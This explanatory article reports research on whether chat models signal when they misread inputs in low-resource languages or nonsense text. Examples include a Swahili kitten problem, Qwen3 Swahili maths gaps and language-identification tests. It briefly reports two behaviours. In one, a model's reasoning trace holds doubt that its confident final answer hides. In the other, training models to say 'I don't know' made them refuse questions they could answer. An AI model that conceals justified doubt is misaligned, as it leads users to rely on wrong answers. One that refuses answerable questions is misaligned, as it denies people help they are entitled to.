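# Do Chat Models Say When They Do Not Understand an Input?

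## What happens when a chat model is sent text it may not understand

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users in conversation. People write to chat models in many languages, including low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Zulu, for which little training text exists. They also paste in garbled or meaningless text, sometimes by accident and sometimes to see how the model responds. A person who gets a message in a language they only partly know will usually say so or ask what it means. A chat model can reply fluently and confidently whether or not it has interpreted the message correctly, and a user who does not already know the answer has little evidence for judging whether the reply is right.

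In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) gave a school-level word problem in Swahili to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In the problem, sisters adopt 7 kittens and learn that their family's two cats, Patchy and Trixie, have given birth. Patchy has had three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12. The task is to find how many kittens the family now has. Patchy has 21, so the total is 40. The model tripled Trixie's 12 instead of the adopted 7, so it gave Patchy 36 kittens and answered 55. Its short reply showed the calculation and expressed no doubt.

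gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which means that it writes working text, the reasoning trace, before the final answer that the user reads. The trace for the kitten problem contains plenty of doubt. It begins with a guess that the language is Swahili. It renders the opening as a statement that Doubtfire's sister runs a home for stray cats, with a question mark after it, and it treats the Swahili for "7 kittens" as ambiguous. None of this appears in the final answer, and Kang and Kim point out that users typically see nothing else.

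So the model misread the problem but named its language correctly, and the signs of trouble it produced while working did not appear in its answer to the user. Each of these can happen without the others, so the question of whether chat models admit to not understanding divides into several. Does a model that cannot name a language also fail to understand it? When a model misreads an input, do its probabilities, activations or trace contain a measurable sign of the failure (an internal signal)? How often does that signal show up in the final answer, and how closely does the answer's stated confidence match the share of answers that are right? How do models respond to meaningless input? Do readers find confident answers more believable than doubtful ones, and do they prefer them? If training favours confident answers, which methods change that?

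### How any text becomes a reply

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, fragments that each have a number. *tiktoken*, the tokeniser for OpenAI's models, will often split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing", because "ing" is common in English words. A token covers about four bytes on average, or roughly four English letters. The method works on any text, even text absent from the data used to build the tokeniser, because it can always split unfamiliar text into smaller pieces. A sentence in Zulu, accidental keystrokes and a row of random symbols all become valid sequences of numbers, so the user gets no error message at this stage.

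The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Strange input may spread the probability over many tokens, but the software can still pick one because the probabilities always add up to one. "I did not understand that" is one of many possible replies, and it will appear only if training has made it likely.

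Most of those probabilities come from pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and punctuation follow regular patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has understood its input.

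### Why some languages fare worse

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most of the text on the web is in a few of them. Much training data comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. It acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English (Common Crawl, 2024). Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) sorted almost 100 of its crawls by language in *FineWeb2* and found that about 40% of the documents were in English. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a public collection of some 30 trillion tokens, languages other than English make up a little less than half.

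The rest is very unevenly divided. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a multilingual model of that name, lists the contents of FineWeb2, which excludes English. Russian has 605 million documents, or 13.26% of the total. Hindi, which has more speakers than Russian, has 21 million, or 0.45%. These counts can overstate how much text a small language has, because an automatic classifier labels each page's language and makes mistakes. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best results by discarding almost 65% of the pages the classifier had labelled as Swahili. The filtered public collections they used for comparison held only limited amounts of Swahili and Telugu.

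Accuracy can fall sharply. Kang and Kim gave the same 125 school-level maths problems to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in ten languages. It solved 96% of them in English, 33% in Swahili, 9% in Yoruba and 8% in Zulu. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) attribute most such gaps between languages to understanding failures, in which a model misreads the input for a task it could otherwise have done. In one of their Swahili examples, the model ignores the condition that one of the oranges is bad.

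### Preference training

Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions well, so developers train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one of the main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as rewarding outputs that align with human preferences and penalising those that do not. Typically, people compare several answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring answers, then adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Preference training is the general name for training a model to give answers that raters, or a reward model built from their choices, score higher.

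This stage strongly affects whether a model admits to having trouble with an input. If raters reward requests for clarification, the model will make them more often. Some experiments have found that raters mark down answers that admit doubt. When they do, the model will admit doubt less often, even when the doubt is justified. Raters who do not check the original question closely are also particularly likely to rate a smooth answer to a misreading of it as highly as a smooth answer to the real question.

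### Fluent nonsense from early neural translation

Before chat models existed, translation systems were already turning meaningless input into fluent sentences. Users noticed this in Google's translation system soon after the company described a new version, built on a neural network, in 2016. *Elephant semifics* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected examples, including one from a reader who typed the Japanese character "nu" 37 times and got "Easy going crazy thoroughly as long as you can not forget." In the blog's *Today's Google Translate poetry* (2018), five random characters typed five times over became "We will send out a certain number of employees". Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times, with the input language set to Maori, produced a prophecy about the end times and the return of Jesus. Alexander Rush, a Harvard computer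 scientist, told the site that such a model learns to always produce something resembling human language, so very unfamiliar input yields output that is fluent but unconnected to it. Researchers came to call these outputs hallucinations, which *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022) defines in simple terms as fluent sentences barely related to the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular kinds of noise in the training data could also produce translations detached from the source.

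Contributors to Language Log asked why people notice such input when the systems did not. In the 2017 post *Electric sheep*, the linguist Geoff Pullum objected that the systems' errors were nothing like a human translator's slips, such as a wrong word or a missed idiom. A commenter suggested that the system, if it could report how likely its translation was to be correct, would rate it very unlikely. The post's author replied that probability hardly applied to networks of this kind, but that a filter in front of the system could catch most of the nonsense. In 2021, *Knowing when you don't know* reported a test of three speech-to-text systems, each set to English and given a French sentence. Google's returned "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community, Catalyst of Celeste." A human listener would have said that the sentence was French, and one reader observed that people need no separate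 training for that, since learning to recognise French includes learning what is not French. Another thought the systems were right to obey the setting. A third gave a counterexample from the Japanese lyric sheet for the Beatles' "Rain", which rendered a line that the band had played backwards as "Stare it down and nourish what comes near you". People who expect words to make sense can also find meaning in noise, though they can ask what was said.

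### Four possible outcomes

Signalled uncertainty means words or a number in the answer indicating that the model may have misread the input or may be wrong. The model can understand or misread an input, and it can signal uncertainty or not, which makes four combinations. In the invented examples below, a user asks in Zulu how long to boil beans that have soaked overnight, and the right answer is one hour.

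| | No uncertainty signalled | Uncertainty signalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | Sound answer: "Boil them for one hour." | Needless hedge: "I may have misread your question, but boil them for one hour." |
| **Misread** | Confident misreading: "Twelve hours." (The model took the question to be about soaking.) | Useful warning: "I think you are asking how long to soak them. If so, twelve hours, but please correct me." |

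Two of the cells are errors in what the model tells the user. The confident misreading is more dangerous because it encourages overreliance. The user acts on a wrong answer, in this example by boiling the beans for twelve hours. The needless hedge does less harm each time, but it leads people to check answers that were right, and if it happens often enough, they start ignoring hedges.

A model that hedged every answer would never commit a confident misreading, but it would also hedge sound answers needlessly. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same title, notes the extreme case of a model that makes no errors because it always outputs "I don't know". Suppose that a model misreads 30 messages out of 100. If it hedges all 100 answers, the user cannot tell from the hedges which messages it misread. If it hedges 27 answers, 24 of which rest on a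 misreading, it leaves six misreadings unmarked, but a user who sees a hedge now has good reason to doubt that the model understood the message. Any fair test must therefore count hedges on the inputs that a model understood as well as on those that it did not.

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", that lowers the stated confidence of a claim. A model that hedges still gives an answer, while one that abstains declines or asks for clarification instead. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also counts expressions of uncertainty as partial abstention, so a study that follows its usage will report more abstention than one that counts only withheld answers. Models can abstain too much, just as they can hedge too much. The survey cites several studies in which training models to say "I don't know" also made them refuse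 questions they could have answered.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low where its answers are usually wrong. OpenAI illustrates this with a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", but a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be, which is harder. gpt-oss-20b faced this harder task with the kitten problem. It knew enough Swahili to pick out the 7, the 12 and the "three times", but not enough to see which number to triple.

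## What it means for a model not to understand an input

A chat model can understand a question in Swahili and still answer it wrongly. In an invented example, a user asks in Swahili when a bus will reach Morogoro if it leaves Dar es Salaam at *saa tatu* in the morning. The journey takes four hours, which the user does not mention. *Saa tatu* literally means "hour three", but Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so the bus leaves at nine. It arrives at one in the afternoon, which in Swahili is *saa saba*, "hour seven".

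A model that gives the bus's departure time as three o'clock has misread the question. If it reads the time as nine o'clock but gives the journey time as six hours, the error is a gap in knowledge. If it gets both facts right but adds them wrongly, its reasoning is faulty. It might also work out in its trace that the bus arrives at one o'clock, then write *saa moja* ("hour one") in its reply. A Swahili reader will take that to mean seven o'clock, so the failure is in writing the reply. In every case the user gets a wrong time and may be unable to tell why.

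Only the misread departure time can count as an understanding failure, and only if the model could otherwise have done the task. That condition excludes tasks the model can't do in any language. It can be tested by giving the model a correct reading and seeing whether it then succeeds. The test also helps separate understanding from knowledge. A good English translation of the bus question would give the time as "nine o'clock", so knowing the Swahili way of counting hours is part of understanding the question. No translation would supply the length of the journey, so that counts as knowledge.

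### Supplying the correct reading

Kang and colleagues ran this test on several open reasoning models in 2025. They divide a model's work on a non-English question into three stages. In the understanding stage, the model puts the question into the main language of its reasoning trace, which is nearly always English. It then reasons in that language. In the generation stage, it writes the final answer, usually in the user's language.

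To repair the understanding stage, the researchers wrote the first lines of the trace themselves, presenting the benchmark's own English version of the problem as the model's understanding of the question. The model then continued the trace, with the original question still in its input. To repair the generation stage, they took the answer from the trace and ignored the reply. If the trace had the right answer and the reply did not, the error arose in the generation stage. They had no comparable repair for the reasoning stage, so they attributed to it the errors that the other two repairs did not explain.

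Their clearest case is Swahili. On PolyMath-Low, a set of 125 school-level maths problems in each language, Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% in English, its best language, and 29.3% in Swahili, its worst of the ten. It solved 88.0% of the Swahili problems when the English version was placed at the start of the trace. Taking the answer from the trace instead gave 31.7%, and doing both gave 90.1%.

The gain from one repair can depend on whether the other is already in place. For Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, taking answers to Swahili problems from the trace added 1.1 points without a translation and 11.8 points with one. A model that has misread a problem rarely has a right answer in its trace that its reply could leave out.

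Kang and colleagues therefore use a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the things that produced it. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Two repairs can come in only two orders, so the sums are short. Let S(0) be the accuracy with no repair, S(U) the accuracy with the translation, S(T) the accuracy with the answer taken from the trace, and S(UT) the accuracy with both. S(best) is the unrepaired accuracy in the model's best language. Then:

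Total gap: H = S(best) − S(0)

Understanding: φU = ½ × [(S(U) − S(0)) + (S(UT) − S(T))]

Generation: φT = ½ × [(S(T) − S(0)) + (S(UT) − S(U))]

Reasoning: φR = H − φU − φT

Negative values of φU or φT count as zero. For Swahili, the total gap is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points. Understanding accounts for (58.7 + 58.4)/2, or about 58.6 points, and generation for (2.4 + 2.1)/2, or about 2.3, which leaves 6.4 for reasoning. Misreading therefore explains 87% of Qwen3-4B's gap on Swahili problems.

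The same formulas give a different picture for some of the other languages that Kang and colleagues tested:

| Language | Solved unaided | Solved with English version | Gap to best language | Due to understanding | Due to generation | Due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% | 67.2 points | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% | 26.6 points | 68% | 5% | 27% |
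| Bengali | 83.2% | 94.4% | 13.3 points | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% | 8.5 points | 22% | 0% | 78% |

German has plenty of training text, and supplying the English version hardly helps. Yet the part of the gap that the formulas assign to reasoning is about as large in German (6.7 points) as in Swahili (6.4). This figure is calculated by subtraction, so it also includes anything that neither repair fixes, such as marking mistakes, and is weak evidence that the model reasons worse about German problems. Kang and colleagues found such mistakes in one set of results for gpt-oss-20b, where the automatic checker had rejected answers that meant the same as the correct one.

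Larger models misread less. Without help, the four Qwen3 models, which have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, solved 7.2%, 29.3%, 61.3% and 73.3% of the Swahili problems, from smallest to largest. gpt-oss-20b solved 78.7%. The English version raised all five scores, by 10 points for gpt-oss-20b and by about 60 for the two smallest models. All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the size of their Swahili gap is weak evidence about the newest models.

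Kang and colleagues also had five models translate sentences from ten languages into English, and GPT-4.1 rated each translation from 0 to 100. These ratings had a correlation of 0.951 with each model's maths accuracy on PolyMath-Low, measured as a share of its accuracy in its best language. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This does not prove that poor translation causes the wrong answers, since a model that has seen more text in a language will probably be better at both translation and other tasks in that language. The translation test is stronger evidence because it changes how the question is read while keeping the model the same.

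### Other explanations for the gain

The English version does not seem to help merely because restating a problem makes a model more careful. When Kang and colleagues put the English version in front of a trace for a problem that was already in English, Qwen3-4B's accuracy went from 96.5% to 95.2%. The exact wording of the opening does not seem to matter much either, since understanding remained the largest part of the gap with each of the three other versions they tried. The language of the reasoning does not explain the gain, because the traces were mostly in English with or without the added lines.

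A fault in the benchmark is harder to exclude. If the Swahili version of a problem contains an error, the English version corrects it, and the test then counts the translator's mistake as the model's failure to understand. But gpt-oss-20b solved 78.7% of the same Swahili problems unaided, so at most about a fifth of them can contain errors that make them unsolvable. Qwen3-4B failed on seven in ten, so such errors can't explain most of its failures.

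The traces are the most direct evidence that the models misread the problems. One Korean problem concerns a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from one o'clock to five. Qwen3-1.7B mistook the candle for a matchstick and read the rate as 2 centimetres a minute. It converted four hours to 240 minutes and answered 480 centimetres, which is correct for the problem as it read it, but the right answer is 8. In a harder Swahili problem about a decimal containing the digits 2, 5 and 1 in a row, Qwen3-4B took the three digits to be the lengths of repeating cycles.

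A more basic objection is that the test treats understanding as the ability to translate into English, but people can follow a joke in their second language without being able to translate it. Treating the two as the same is reasonable for a model that reasons in English, because a condition missing from its trace is unlikely to affect its answer. Kang and colleagues accept that this may not suit models that reason in another language, such as Russian, which may have no separate understanding stage. A chat model that writes no trace would need a different version of the test.

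The test is also less reliable for single problems than for averages. Kang and colleagues label a problem as understood if the model solves it unaided, and as an understanding failure if the model solves it only with the translation. They set aside problems that it fails both ways, since these may be too hard. But the models choose their words partly at random and can get a problem wrong on one run and right on the next, so the test will label some arithmetic slips as understanding failures. It will also label a problem as understood when a model misreads the question but gets the right answer by luck, which is easiest in a multiple-choice test. The researchers used these labels to train and score detectors of understanding failure, so wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is.

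### From maths problems to ordinary text

Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, science and engineering, and say that other subjects need checking. Problems in these subjects suit the test because each has one correct answer, and a single misread word can change it. Misreading part of an ordinary message often matters less. A model that misses one clause of a request for a birthday message can still write a usable message, and the user can correct a misunderstanding in the next turn.

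In another respect, maths problems are probably easier for a model than ordinary text. Numbers and formulas look the same in every language, so a model can get a good deal out of a problem whose words it cannot read. PolyMath's three difficulty levels allow a rough check. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary language, excluding formulas and numbers, makes up 88% of the text at the low level, 46% at the medium level and 61% at the high level. In Swahili, Qwen3-4B reached 30% of its English accuracy at the low level, 61% at the medium level and 53% at the high level. Relative to English, it did worst on the problems with the most words, even though those were the easiest. Telugu follows the same order, with 72%, 87% and 76%. This comparison is not conclusive because the levels also differ in difficulty, but it gives no reason to expect a model that misreads word problems to cope better with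 ordinary text such as a letter from a landlord.

A newer study, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (Da Silva and Eicher, 2026), tests something closer to everyday reading. It gave five recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3) articles to read and asked questions about them. The 150 articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in a very wide range of languages. The study used 18 of these languages, from English and Portuguese to Fon, spoken mainly in Benin, and Ayacucho Quechua, from Peru. Only the language of the article changed. The questions and answers were always in English, so trouble writing Fon could not lower a model's score for reading it.

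The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. Their main results cover questions that require inference, combining paragraphs or working out an article's purpose. The average score was 0.456 with the English article and 0.395 with the Portuguese one. The average across the 16 other languages was 0.078 lower than in English, or about 17%. All five models scored lower in these languages, with drops ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest score in English.

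Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring. The reference answers are in English and follow the English article, so a model given that article can reuse its wording, while a model given a Portuguese article has to find its own English words and can lose points for a correct answer. The drop was largest, at 0.242, on questions that asked for a detail stated in the text, and only 0.044 on questions about the purpose of an article, which fits this explanation.

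Da Silva and Eicher's comparison with Portuguese is more informative for this reason, since the model has to translate in both cases. They subtract the drop for Portuguese from the average drop for the 16 languages, which leaves a net gap of about 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.020). This may understate the loss of comprehension, because Portuguese is the baseline and the models may not read it perfectly either. Still, on text of this kind, the average loss beyond the drop from leaving English is small, and far smaller than Qwen3-4B's collapse in Swahili.

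The average covers large differences between languages. The net gap was 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 for Aymara and 0.043 for Fon, but the models did 0.016 better in Swahili than in Portuguese. So it makes little sense to call Swahili a language that chat models do not understand. Qwen3-4B misreads most of a set of Swahili word problems, while larger and newer models can read a Swahili article about as well as a Portuguese one. The models may do better on these religious articles if they were trained on them. The researchers found a slightly smaller gap for articles that predate a model's training cutoff (0.076) than for later ones (0.086), so familiarity may help a little.

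### Comprehension in degrees

The article study suggests that understanding is a matter of degree, although right or wrong answers to maths problems can make it look all-or-nothing. In a side experiment, da Silva and Eicher asked four of the models 36 of the questions without the article. The models still scored 0.285, using general knowledge and clues in the questions. Adding the article in English raised the score by 0.147. The gain was 0.090 in Swahili and 0.087 in Portuguese, but only 0.026 in Aymara, 0.016 in Ayacucho Quechua and 0.006 in Fon. The sample is small and the researchers give no margins of error. Even so, the result suggests that answers can be a misleading measure of comprehension, because a model can give a partly correct answer about a text from which it has taken almost nothing.

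The errors were usually partial as well. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classify 2,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair based on the English article and the other on a translation. They chose many of the pairs because the second answer seemed worse, so the counts do not show how common errors are in general. The classifier rated 64.4% of the answers based on translations as correct and 22.9% as incomplete. It found that 7.0% added something the article did not support and 1.5% contradicted the reference answer. When an answer was correct in English but faulty in another language, the fault was usually missing content. Human raters agreed with the classifier's exact category only 47.5% of the time, so the precise percentages are not very reliable.

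Human raters, like the automatic scores, favoured answers based on articles in higher-resource languages, though weakly. Raters compared two answers by the same model to the same question, one based on an article in a higher-resource language and the other on an article in a lower-resource language, without knowing which was which. They chose a winner in 138 cases, and in 85 of these (61.6%) they chose the answer from the higher-resource language. One would expect a more lopsided result if the models had understood nothing in the lower-resource languages, although raters may also have missed errors in fluent answers. When raters scored single answers for adequacy, they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.072, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the researchers had set 0.67 as the acceptable minimum. The choices between two answers are therefore better evidence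 than the ratings, though there were only 138 of them.

Da Silva and Eicher measured how well models answer questions, and they say their conclusion is more limited than the claim that models "do not understand" the weaker languages.

A model can understand part of an input, but understanding failure can still have a yes-or-no definition because the definition refers to a task. The same partial reading can be good enough for one question but not for another. gpt-oss-20b's reading of the kitten problem included Trixie's 12 kittens, so it would probably have been enough to answer a question about Trixie, but it was not enough to find the total. A warning can be equally specific. "I am not sure whether Patchy had three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted or as Trixie had" would help the user far more than a general remark that the model's Swahili is weak.

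### The objection that models take no part in language

All of these tests measure understanding by what a model can do with a text. Some philosophers reject that starting point, and their objection applies to English as much as to Swahili. Many of them draw on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities such as informing, debating and playing a role. He called these activities language games. In *Wittgenstein says*, Franke argues on this basis that ChatGPT does not speak English. A model can produce the string "hi!" without greeting anyone, and it can write a promise without being bound by it. Franke admits that readers may not like this wide sense of "speaking".

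Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion from a branch of cognitive science that treats language as something people do with their bodies and with one another. They argue that language requires a body, participation in a shared activity and something to lose, which they call precariousness, and that language models have none of these. They add that a model's output seems meaningful only to the extent that the relations between tokens in its training data capture what the words mean. Their example is that multilingual models perform poorly outside the dominant languages.

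Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, presents the version of the objection that is hardest to answer with evidence. People who assert something take on a commitment. Others can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible if it is false. Fenoglio argues that a model's output enters this practice but the model has no position in it. Human readers decide whether the output is correct, and humans answer for what happens when someone relies on it. Since the criterion concerns a position in a social practice, no behaviour could show that a model meets it, not even a perfect score in Swahili. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

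Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether language models can understand language. According to Beran's *Alone Together*, Gubelmann thinks that they do not yet understand it but sees no obstacle in principle, because mastering a language consists in using it. Gubelmann also argues that preference training brings models into practices governed by norms, since it rewards some uses of language over others. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that a reward is not a reason to the model, which can neither reflect on it nor reject it. On that view, people use models within linguistic practices, but the models do not take part in them.

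Asking whether chat models signal their misreadings does not require settling this dispute. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "understanding" has no agreed definition, and that the same machine may have it under one definition and lack it under another. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates functional understanding from the human kind and recommends describing in functional terms what a model can do. The useful question is then which concrete tasks the system performs reliably. Lin also warns against treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires.

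A functional definition suffices here because the philosophical objection cannot explain the differences that matter to users. If Fenoglio is right, Qwen3-4B holds no position in any language game, in English or Swahili. Yet it solves 96.5% of the problems in English and 29.3% in Swahili, and a correct translation closes most of the gap without changing the model's social standing. The term "understanding failure" refers to whatever differs between the two cases, without implying anything about minds.

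The objection does affect how to read a sentence such as "I may have misread your question". If Fenoglio is right, the sentence is not a confession, and the model takes no responsibility by producing it. The user alone has to catch the mistake, which makes a dependable warning more valuable. Fenoglio accepts that a system could report reliably on its own workings without committing itself to anything. A Swahili speaker asking about a bus needs the warning to be reliable, which means it should appear much more often when the model has misread the departure time than when it has not.

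## Using a language without being able to name it

A chat model could warn users, "I do not recognise this language". This warning would be a good guide if models understood the languages they can name and misread all the others. People, however, can have one of these abilities without the other. A Spanish speaker may follow most of a notice in Asturian while taking it for oddly spelled Spanish, and a tourist may recognise Finnish by its double vowels without being able to read it. Researchers have nevertheless used language identification (naming the language a text is written in) to find out which languages a model knows.

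### How many languages models can name

Chen, Adebara and colleagues (2024), in *Fumbling in Babel*, took this approach to ChatGPT. Their test set, Babel-670, has 15 sentences in each of 670 languages, most of them African. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, ten sentences at a time. GPT-4 named the right language for 28% of the sentences and GPT-3.5 for 17%, counting alternative names and sister dialects as correct. The prompt required a language name for every sentence, and both models always gave one, so most of the names were wrong.

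GPT-4's score rose to 66% when the prompt listed the ten or so correct names in jumbled order. A model that recognised 28% of the sentences and picked from ten names at random for the rest would score about 35%, so GPT-4 must have had some information about many languages that it could not name unaided. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 would score 26%. It scored 25%, so the list only improved its odds when guessing. Chen and colleagues argue that a model which truly identified the languages would do equally well with or without a list. That is a strict standard, since people also recognise names that they can't recall.

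The form of the answer mattered too. When asked for a three-letter language code instead of a name, GPT-3.5 got 2% right, and 17% after seeing one worked example. A model can therefore give a wrong label because it has trouble with the label rather than the language.

Current models name many more languages, at least when given more text. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, showed three models 16 sentences in an unnamed language, each with an English translation, and asked for the language's name. GPT-5.6 Luna named 80% of the 195 languages, Gemma 4 named 66% and Qwen3.6 named 59%. Showing them 256 pairs instead of 16 did not help. These scores are not directly comparable with those on Babel-670, where models had to name each language from a single sentence and far more of the languages were small African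 ones. The models still failed to name between a fifth and two fifths of the languages, enough to raise the question of what models can do with a language they can't name.

### Grammar questions about unnamed languages

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can work out a grammar rule from examples. The model reads the sentence pairs and answers a question about the unnamed language, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. In Hausa, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three", so the numeral comes after the noun. The correct answers come from Grambank, a database where linguists have recorded the grammatical features of 2,467 languages. The main test uses 22 features that a careful reader could in principle identify from ordinary sentences.

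A model can also answer from memory. Given the Hausa sentences, Qwen3.6 named Hausa and recalled the right order. To measure how much the models remember, the researchers also asked the questions with only the language's name and no text. Gemma 4's accuracy was 5.9 points higher with 128 sentence pairs than with the name alone. The text added 7.1 points for the languages that Gemma 4 could not name from 16 pairs, and 5.3 points for those it could. If the model could use a text only by recognising its language, the gain should have come from the languages it could name.

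This does not mean that Gemma 4 does better on languages it can't name, since it probably recalls less about them and so has more room for improvement. On languages written in Latin script, it answered 82% of the questions correctly when its answer also named the language correctly, and 76% when it did not. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 81% and 72%. Always choosing the most common answer among the world's languages would be right about 61% of the time, so both models did much better than that without naming the language. But some of those answers concern languages that the model could have named if asked.

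The questions are about grammar, so a model could answer them without understanding what the sentences mean. The English translations mattered little. Removing them, or shuffling them so that they no longer matched the sentences, changed the two open models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points with up to 128 sentences. The sentences seem to have helped mainly by getting the models to use what they had already learned about the language or related languages.

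### Languages that none of the models could name

Zhang and colleagues blocked such memories by enciphering the text with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout. Reshuffling a language's own letters was not enough, because 87% of the languages in Latin script have a set of special characters that no other language in the study shares. Qwen3.6 still named a few of the languages and cited their accents. The final cipher therefore replaces letters and accents separately, using a pool common to all the languages, and swaps vowels only for vowels so that the words still look pronounceable. Of the 127 enciphered languages, Gemma 4 could name none, Qwen3.6 at most one and GPT-5.6 Luna four or five.

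On the languages that at least one model could identify in plain text, the cipher cut Gemma 4's accuracy from 79.8% to 64.6%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 60.3%. The English translations now made a difference, mostly because the models copied English grammar from them. For example, Qwen3.6 matched the enciphered Hausa for "three months" to the English word by word and wrongly answered that the numeral comes first. Copying from English often goes unnoticed because English shares the right answer in 62% of cases. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classed 74% of the languages with other word orders as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations.

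The researchers also looked for natural languages that would serve the same purpose as the cipher. They found 24 that none of the three models could reliably identify, including Burushaski, Brahui, Nuer and Dyula, and asked the two open models about every feature that Grambank records for these languages. Always choosing the most common answer scores 74.8%, and neither model beat that, however much text it had. On the 952 questions where the most common answer is wrong, Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 41.0% with only the language's name to 36.7% with 16 sentence pairs, and Qwen3.6's fell from 46.6% to 35.5%.

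These results seem to conflict with the 7.1-point gain on languages that Gemma 4 can't name, partly because the languages differ. Another model could identify most of the roughly 66 languages, out of 195, that Gemma 4 failed to name, so they probably appear in a fair amount of training text. The questions also differ, since the larger set includes features that a few hundred sentences may not reveal. On the 22 easier features, and on the 15 unidentified languages in Latin script, both open models beat the most common answer by only about two points.

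Partial recognition could explain both results. A model that can't name a language may still recognize its family or region from familiar-looking words, and then answer using the grammar of a related language. This would help with many of the languages that only Gemma 4 failed to name, but much less with those that none of the three models could name. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and some of their other results fit it. Enciphering the 15 unidentified languages lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 8.1 points, even though it already couldn't name them. The familiar look of the words may have been helping, or enciphered text may be harder to process because it breaks into about 1.3 times as many tokens. Comparing individual languages would be more informative, since partial recognition should lead to better answers about Dyula, a close relative of the better-documented Bambara, than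 about Burushaski, which has no known relatives.

Wrong names can also show partial recognition. GPT-4 scored 20% on Babel-670 when only the exact name counted, and 28% when a different name for the language or a sister dialect, such as Northeastern Dinka for Southwestern Dinka, also counted. Similarly, *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash misidentified a spoken language, they usually chose another from the same part of the world.

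### Reading a language through its relatives

Grammar questions measure comprehension indirectly. *How Well do LLMs know Finno-Ugric Languages?* (Kuulmets, Purason and Fishel, 2025) gives a more direct measure by testing Meta's Llama models on Võro (south-eastern Estonia), Livonian (Latvia) and Komi (northern Russia), three very small languages related to Finnish and Estonian. The models do not officially support any of them. An earlier project to gather training text found only 14 million characters of Võro and 2.6 million of Livonian, compared with 579 million of Komi.

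These are the scores of the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, after it had seen five worked examples of each task. Guessing would score about 14% on the topic task and 25% on the reading questions. The translation score, BLEU, measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Topic of a sentence | Reading questions | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 89.6% | 91.8% | 37.1 |
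| Estonian | 89.6% | 88.5% | 41.0 |
| Võro | 86.4% | 73.8% | 30.3 |
| Komi | 87.2% | 73.8% | 21.9 |
| Livonian | 77.6% | 42.6% | 16.1 |

The model could usually identify the topic of a Livonian sentence, but it answered fewer than half of the questions on Livonian passages correctly. Answering those questions usually requires understanding how the words fit together, whereas a few recognisable words can be enough to identify a topic. Each language had only 127 reading questions, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Livonian and the other languages is large.

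A model can use what it has learned about one language to read a close relative of which it has seen very little. Kuulmets and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained further on mostly Estonian text. The further training raised the model's translation score for Võro, a close relative of Estonian, from 7.8 to 16.2, while its score for Komi fell from 5.4 to 3.6. A model could mistake Võro for badly spelled Estonian and still get much of the message right.

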